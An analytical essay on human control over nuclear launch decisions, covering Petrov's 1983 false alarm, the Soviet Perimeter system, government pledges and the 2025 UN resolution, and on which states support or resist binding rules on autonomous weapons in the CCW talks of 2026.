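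Target recognition software may one day make fewer mistakes than drone pilots do. If Ukraine still required a pilot to select each target, it might be acting out of moral conviction or to reassure the allies who arm it. We would need to know what its commanders said in private to tell which.

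## Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands

Ukrainian drone makers add autonomy because jamming cuts the link between a pilot and the drone. Nuclear planners worry that an enemy's first strike could similarly cut a country's leaders off from its missiles. Yet no government has said it would let AI decide to launch, and several have promised not to. Governments come closer to agreement on this than on any other military use of AI, but they probably give up little by holding back.

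### Where AI could enter

A nuclear-armed state needs sensors to detect an attack, staff to interpret their data, someone with authority to decide, and a secure way to send orders. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. A state could add AI to it at any of five stages.

| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | It reports a launch that never happened |
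| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | It gives a wrong answer with high confidence |
| Advice | Compare possible responses | It leaves out waiting as an option |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | It starts a war by mistake |
| Transmission | Route the order and check that it is genuine | It passes on a forged order or blocks a real one |

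Governments have made firm pledges only about the launch decision itself. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes problems that arise before that decision. Developers have little data for training nuclear AI systems, and good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat. Officers under pressure may also trust a program's recommendation too readily because it looks more objective than a colleague's. A leader could therefore make the launch decision based on a machine's mistake.

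### The false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had registered as the flames of rising missiles.

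Petrov later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new. The ground radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to detect anything. He admitted he had not been certain.

An example with invented numbers shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose the satellites always detect a real attack but also raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when an attack might be 100 times as likely, that rises to about 9%. But if half of all false alarms show five missiles and only 1% of real attacks would begin with five, the chance that a five-missile alarm in a crisis is real falls to about 0.2%.

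A computer could have reached the same conclusion as Petrov if it had been programmed to expect a real attack to be large. Modern software that compared data from several satellites might also have recognised that the signal was sunlight. These are good reasons to use AI for warning, where fewer false alarms would make everyone safer. But engineers have to test such software without any recordings of a real nuclear attack, and the next false alarm may have a cause they didn't anticipate.

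Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leader would still have had to believe it, and the radars would have found no missiles a few minutes later. The alarm may therefore have come less close to causing a war than people often say. Petrov's job was to assess the warning. If a program had replaced him and passed the alarm on as genuine, a human would still have decided whether to launch, which would have satisfied a promise of human control over that decision.

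### Why automated launch has little military value

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. Automated launch would save the few minutes a leader spends deciding. The value of those minutes depends on what the country would lose by waiting.

Suppose that a country keeps part of its arsenal on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find. If it waits and the attack is real, it loses its land-based missiles but can still retaliate, at a cost of 100 points. Launching on a false alarm would cost 10,000 points, because it would start a nuclear war. Launching at once then makes sense only if the chance *p* that the attack is real satisfies

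100*p* > 10,000(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 99%. A country without submarines might lose 5,000 points by waiting, and its threshold would be about 67%. In the crisis example the chance was 9% even before Petrov considered the number of missiles, so neither country should have launched.

Automated launch therefore has almost no military utility for a country whose forces would survive a first strike, and a mistake could be the worst in history. Leaders also have a personal reason to refuse it, since it would take away the most important decision they might ever face. They have sometimes shared the authority to launch when they feared being killed. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him, which still left the decision to officers who could hesitate.

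### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The strongest reason for automation is fear of a *decapitation strike*, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order a reply. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, built for this case. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors then checked for flashes, tremors and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checked whether its links to the general staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

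By these accounts, the leadership considered and rejected a version of Perimeter without the officers, though the system is often called a doomsday machine. It was also designed to wait for actual explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it, argued that it made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching in a panic.

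That is a serious argument, though submarines at sea give a leader much the same assurance. Perimeter did little to deter anyone at first, because Moscow kept it secret and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty.

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence academics, proposed in War on the Rocks an AI system with responses chosen in advance, which "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. Unlike Perimeter, such a system would have to act on warning, before any explosion had confirmed the attack, and so would be exposed to the kind of error that Petrov caught. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the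 idea within weeks, although he wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces.

Automation would look more useful to a government with a small arsenal in places the enemy knows, a capital within a few minutes' reach of enemy missiles, and officers it does not trust. Britain also worries about losing its leaders, but it has a simpler solution, which is for each prime minister to write letters telling the commanders of its missile submarines what to do if the government has been destroyed. A dictator who fears a coup may be less willing to give a naval officer that power.

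North Korea comes closest to this description. Under its nuclear law of September 2022, an attack that endangers its command system will trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, and the law does not mention AI. Still, the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 must have made leaders who fear decapitation think it more likely.

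### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | Commitment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Leaves room for AI in the systems around them |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Does not say which actions are critical |
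| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for such actions | A policy that a later president can change |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covers only the decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Demand for human control and oversight of entire command systems | Not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
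| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" | Covers only the decision |

The three Western powers first used their joint wording in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The wording covers more than the sentence Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima on 16 November 2024, because "informing" a decision includes warning and assessment, and "executing" it includes sending the orders. But the powers promise only that people will be involved, which would be true even if an officer had just one minute to confirm a program's conclusion. In December 2024, the US Congress added a statement of policy to its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the requirement for human action in carrying them out.

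None of these pledges is a treaty, and none defines human control or provides for inspection. The Western pledge has at least outlasted the US administration that first made it. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on 31 October on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, repeated the pledge nine months into President Trump's second term.

### The vote of 2025

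The occasion for that statement was a Mexican draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the General Assembly's first on the subject. Mexico had consulted other governments since July and proposed no new institution or budget. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it (United Nations, 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan were among those abstaining.

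In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked for more than the nuclear powers had promised. It demanded human control and oversight of the command systems themselves, including any AI in them. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they put this into practice.

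France, Britain and the United States said they could not support the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some merit, since better software might have helped during the 1983 false alarm. Australia voted for the text but made much the same point. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar, and that Pakistan thought the resolution ignored the risks outside command systems and the differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems.

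Russia objected to holding the discussion at all. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the initiative was premature and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants. He added that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations". He was right about the definitions, but the United States and China had agreed on a sentence without them. Of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, Russia is the only one without a pledge that the resolution could cite.

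### Refusals and a new pledge in 2026

The parties to the NPT met again in spring 2026 to review the treaty. An opinion article in InDepthNews (2026) claimed that Russia had blocked language on AI and nuclear command in earlier drafts by insisting on wording too hedged to mean anything. This is one commentator's account, though it fits Russia's vote a few months earlier. The conference president could not get agreement on any of four drafts, and diplomats interviewed for Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) described a deadlock between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The dispute over AI did not decide the outcome, and even agreed wording on AI would have been lost with the rest of the document.

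The 2025 resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. On 19 October 2026, India told the disarmament committee that it supported human decision-making on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained on the resolution less than a year earlier, so its abstention evidently did not mean that it wanted machines to decide.

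### Restraint that costs little

All three explanations predict strong restraint on nuclear launch if a person has time to decide, so we could not tell from thirty more years of human control which one caused the restraint.

The votes and pledges are a little more informative. Five nuclear-armed states have ruled out letting a machine decide to launch, the one use of AI they had little need for. None of the nine voted for a resolution that might also have restricted AI in warning and planning, where they expect it to help. This is what we would expect if utility sets the limits of restraint. They may also resent being told what to do by countries without nuclear weapons, and Russia came close to saying so. The three Western powers showed some sense of obligation too, since they did not want to vote against the resolution without repeating their own commitment in the same speech.

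Outsiders also could not easily tell whether a government had broken its promise. Perimeter was on duty for about eight years before the public heard of it. If a government could automate part of its launch system in secret, only the fear of error, the leader's wish to stay in charge and any moral objection of its own would hold it back.

Better evidence of moral stigma would come from a government that had good reasons to automate and refused. The closest case is the Soviet leadership, which feared a decapitation strike and had most of the necessary machinery but kept officers in Perimeter's bunker. Fear of a mistaken launch is enough to explain that decision, though, without any moral objection. Governments' pledges may face a harder test in future. If AI made submarines easier to find, waiting would be riskier, and the threshold for launching in the example would fall from 99% towards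 67%. Governments that still kept their pledges would then be giving up some military benefit.

Promises that require states to give up little can still become norms. The 1899 declaration on gas shells did, though the ban on dropping explosives from balloons, made the same year, lapsed. A pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands has a better chance of becoming a norm than the balloon ban did, as long as automated launch remains militarily unwise, because people will have time to come to see it as wrong.

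Whether the pledge would restrain other uses of AI depends on the reason people give for it. If a human must decide because a mistake could destroy whole countries, that reason hardly applies to a small drone. Australia, explaining its vote, quoted its foreign minister's broader reason that human judgement and conscience must constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners could apply that reason to a drone that chooses which soldier to kill. A government that wanted such drones could answer that nuclear weapons are a special case, and point to its nuclear pledge as proof that it takes human control seriously.

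## Which states champion and which resist prohibitions

In December 2025, 118 governments voted for human control over nuclear command systems, and none of them had nuclear weapons. Votes like this may mean that states condemn weapons they do not need. This would also fit the 1899 Hague conference, where delegates readily renounced gas shells that nobody yet had, and the mine treaty, which some countries left after they came to want mines again. Autonomous weapons are a good test of this explanation, because governments have argued about them in Geneva for more than a decade and some now use them.

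### What the claim predicts

A ban helps a government by keeping the weapon out of other countries' hands, and costs it the use of the weapon itself. Let B be the harm that the ban would spare a country, and G the military gain it would give up, this time over all the wars it expects to fight. M is the importance the government attaches to outlawing the weapon on moral grounds, including the credit it would get for doing so. It supports a ban if

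B + M > G

If states condemn only what they do not need, M is close to zero and they divide according to B and G. Rich states with large armed forces should then resist, because they can build the best versions. Producers should resist more than buyers, because they would also lose sales. A country under threat should resist if it expects the enemy to cheat, but if the enemy is ahead, it may support a ban that would hold.

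The prediction for poor states depends on what the weapon costs. Few of them could build a nuclear weapon. But some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to make, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, points out in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). A government that cannot afford an air force might find them attractive. Poor countries would then have something to lose from a ban, at least if they expected to fight.

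A large majority for a ban is little evidence of stigma, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 160 governments are at peace and make no autonomous weapons, so G is 2 and B is 5 for each of them. Another 30 are producers or face a dangerous neighbour. For them G is 60, and B is only 20 because they doubt their rivals would comply. If no government cares about the morality of the weapon, the vote for a ban is 160 to 30. If every government cares a good deal, so that M is 30, the vote is still 160 to 30, since 20 + 30 is less than 60. Only the votes of the 30 could reveal a stigma, and only if M were above 40.

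### Counting supporters

In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), Ondřej Rosendorf examined which governments support a ban on autonomous weapons. He concluded that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition. Frank Sauer had advised campaigners to ask for something other than a ban, so the passage suited his argument. He posted it when the article came out, according to Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research.

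Rosendorf's forecast has held up. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules in November 2026. South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. All four make advanced weapons, and three of them are at war or face a heavily armed neighbour, so the claim about need fits them well. But all four also stayed out of the mine treaty, and there are too few major producers to test statistically whether they resist binding rules because they need this weapon or because they dislike arms treaties in general.

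Among the other governments, support depends on what they are asked to support.

| What governments backed | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| UN committee resolution looking towards "future negotiation" | November 2025 | 156, with 5 against and 8 abstaining |
| UN committee resolution on negotiating an instrument | October 2026 | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count | August 2026 | 130 |
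| Binding rules, at the CCW's review conference | November 2026 | About 100 |
| Negotiations based on the draft then before the CCW | August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties |

The rows count different groups, because 193 countries can vote in the General Assembly and only 128 belong to the CCW. Even so, 163 is 84% of the first group and 66 is 52% of the second. The earlier resolution also required little of the states that voted for it. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots itself called the text modest and regretted that it did not start negotiations. The higher total in the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that support is broad and slightly growing, but not how many of those governments would give up a weapon they wanted.

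Votes on nuclear weapons follow a similar pattern. The 122 states that adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 had no nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised under the NPT never to acquire any, so G was almost zero for them. Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined the treaty. Yet Japan sponsors a resolution every year in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that it passed in October by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. A government can evidently vote for abolition in general while avoiding a treaty that would require it to change its defence policy.

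A majority vote against autonomous weapons is slightly better evidence of stigma than the majority vote against nuclear weapons, because no earlier treaty forbids autonomous weapons and many of the countries voting could afford them. It is still weak evidence, since most of these countries do not expect a war.

Citizens' opinions follow national need less closely. In the second Ipsos poll, majorities opposed autonomous weapons even in five countries especially active in developing them, according to results published by Stop Killer Robots: 58% in Russia, 56% in Britain, 55% in the United States, and 53% in both China and Israel. These figures are only a little below the 62% average. The governments of the United States, Russia and Israel have still opposed binding rules.

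### What the expert group agreed

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group finished three years of work by agreeing on the elements of a possible "instrument", a word chosen to leave open whether it would be binding. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had accepted a definition of the weapons after years of failing to agree on one. The text also affirms that humanitarian law applies, that complying with it requires human judgement and control, and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

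The following week, governments gave their views of the text at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway regretted the loss of passages requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable or traceable. Panama, Ireland and Cuba mentioned the removal of ethical considerations. Austria said a few delegations had demanded many of the changes at the last minute. РБК-Україна reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours revising the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

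The deletion of ethics matters for the stigma explanation because an ethical objection singles out killing by machine. Humanitarian law restrains an attack because of whom it harms, and it applies equally to piloted drones. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that better technology could not fix the problem and called it a "moral red line". The agreed text includes neither a moral red line nor the ICRC's proposed prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

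Russia, one of the objectors, told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that these weapons had big advantages, including in reducing harm in war. It accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form that should take.

India was more defensive, and asked that "stigmatization of emerging technologies" be avoided. Its objection suggests that it expected stigma to have some effect, though it was also protecting civilian research. The United States changed its position on an important word, "control". In March it refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a ban. In September it praised a text that included both control and human judgement. Other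 governments had pushed back hard, so disapproval may have had some effect, but the United States conceded little because the document isn't binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. РБК-Україна adds that they wanted a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for the same deadline the week before.

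Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the organisers had to cancel some formal meetings. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome.

A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called on delegates to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions",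 and by half past three both were gone.

Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, the experts will recommend its legal form in 2028. Any of the 128 parties can still block a binding agreement, though Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said one was still possible.

Military need explains who opposed binding rules at the conference, but it explains less well why Russia kept disputing the wording after the text had lost its legal force. Russia may have feared that the word "negotiate" would lead to a treaty later, or that a document about "prohibitions" would make its drones look illegitimate. The delegation itself reportedly said that Moscow had given it no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

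The consensus rule also makes the other governments' positions harder to interpret. Antena 3 reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. But the United States could be helpful without risking a treaty as long as Russia was certain to block one. Some of the 100 or so supporters may also quietly want autonomous weapons, and they could get credit for speaking in favour of binding rules while relying on Russia to block those rules.

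### A declaration that bound nobody

Some governments have refused to sign even declarations with no legal force, which suggests that they don't resist only because a treaty would limit their armed forces. The REAIM summits on the responsible military use of AI have produced several such declarations. China endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, according to Volpi Hiebert. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

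These refusals suggest that a promise can hurt a government politically even if no court could enforce it, because critics can quote it when the government breaks its word. The American refusal also followed a change of president and a Pentagon order to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the government's attitude to such promises changed much more than the army's need for AI.

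The other countries that did not sign are harder to explain. Fifty participants refused or held back, and they cannot all be major producers of military AI. If need determined a country's position, countries with no use for such systems would readily sign a declaration restricting them. Some may have disliked the wording or wanted to avoid offending Washington, but either reason would mean that a country's position depends on more than its own need for the weapon.

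### Ukraine, China and America's allies

Ukraine is the hardest case for the claim to explain. It is fighting for survival and makes AI-guided drones in large numbers, and Russia, its enemy, blocked the talks. Yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports secondhand that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. A government that judged only by immediate need would be expected to side with Russia.

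Ukraine may have self-interested reasons to be open to a protocol. A rule requiring a person to select each target would constrain it fairly little, since most of its known strikes already comply. It also depends on European governments that favour regulation, and a binding rule might restrain Russia. But Ukraine has used landmines while belonging to a treaty that banned them, so its openness to a protocol is better evidence that it values being seen to accept limits than that it would comply with them during a war.

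China's position is ambiguous, perhaps deliberately. It has at times supported some kind of ban. In September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which committed it to nothing, but in November the Guardian counted it among the countries open to a protocol. Volpi Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and striking targets on land, at sea and in space.

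China may be willing to accept rules that leave most of its own weapons alone. If a treaty covered only weapons that nobody can switch off after launch, a country could sign it and still build thousands of drones that choose their own targets. China would also expect to benefit from a ban if it thought the United States was ahead and would obey. Both interpretations fit the claim about need, which is a weakness, because without an independent estimate of what China expects to gain from the weapons and from a ban, any position it took could be called self-interested.

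Several American allies also preferred a non-binding agreement, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to a Guardian list relayed by Antena 3. The same report lists European and NATO states among those open to a protocol, so the camps overlap. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument but would work towards one that everyone supported. That position is compatible with preferring a non-binding instrument.

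These six countries are both allies of the United States and makers of advanced weapons, so we cannot tell whether they were following Washington or their own arms industries. Belgium is more informative, because it belongs to NATO and still sponsored the seven-state proposal. Norway, which borders Russia, called for negotiations in September. So did the Philippines, an American ally with a dangerous maritime dispute with China. Evidently, neither an alliance with the United States nor a threatening neighbour determines a state's position.

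Pakistan is another country under threat that wants rules. It argued in March that governments should judge proposed safeguards by whether they meet this century's challenges, not by whether their wording already appears in humanitarian law. Its main rival, India, has a larger economy and could probably outspend it on autonomous weapons. Pakistan's position therefore fits the version of the claim in which a country uses a ban to hold back a stronger enemy, but it would fit a moral objection equally well.

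### A treaty without the main users

Countries that want binding rules can start negotiations without waiting for Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes how Article 8 of the CCW lets any member propose negotiations on a new protocol. If a majority of the 128 members agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference, which non-members may also attend. Supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, or outside the UN, as countries did for cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that governments could agree on a treaty in 15 months.

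The campaign argues that governments which still value international law should go ahead with a treaty even if others refuse, partly because stigma can influence countries outside it. This seems to have happened with landmines, which most non-members stopped making and exporting. Singapore disagreed in September. It also hopes for binding rules, but said that a treaty without the states best able to build and use the weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa and South Korea also warned against splitting the talks between several forums. South Africa wants a treaty, so the objection does not come only from countries trying to prevent one.

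How much such a treaty could achieve depends on who would have used the weapons without it. Suppose that 100 governments could use autonomous weapons in the next ten years and that 70 of them join a ban. The 70 join partly because they have little use for the weapons, so each has only a 2% chance of using them. Each of the other 30 has a 12% chance. The treaty makes its members 80% less likely to use the weapons. (All the numbers are invented.)

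| Situation | Expected users among the 70 | Expected users among the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Treaty that affects only its members | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Treaty that also makes outsiders a third less likely to use the weapons | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

If the treaty affects only its members, nearly four of the five expected users remain, even though the members obey it very well. This illustrates the reply to the campaign that a ban binds the states with the least to give up. But a modest effect on the 30 non-members would prevent slightly more use than the much stronger effect on the 70 members. The campaign and Singapore therefore disagree mostly about whether stigma would affect non-members.

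A stigma on autonomous weapons would probably affect the states that resist a ban less than the stigma on landmines did, because other governments can see whether a country exports mines but not whether a software update has enabled its drones to select targets. Russia has also praised autonomous weapons in a UN meeting, which suggests that it would not be easy to shame.

A treaty could still restrain its members once they have more to give up, as the mine treaty did with Finland. Governments that now find it easy to renounce autonomous weapons might want them badly in ten years. If they had signed a treaty, they would have to withdraw publicly to get them, and perhaps build an industry from nothing.

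An Article 8 proposal needs the support of 65 CCW members. By the campaign's count, 66 had said before the September session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. That number meets the threshold, but the draft was stronger then, and some of the 66 may have expected the consensus rule to spare them a decision. A written request from the Secretary-General would require each of them to answer without being assured that Russia would block the result.
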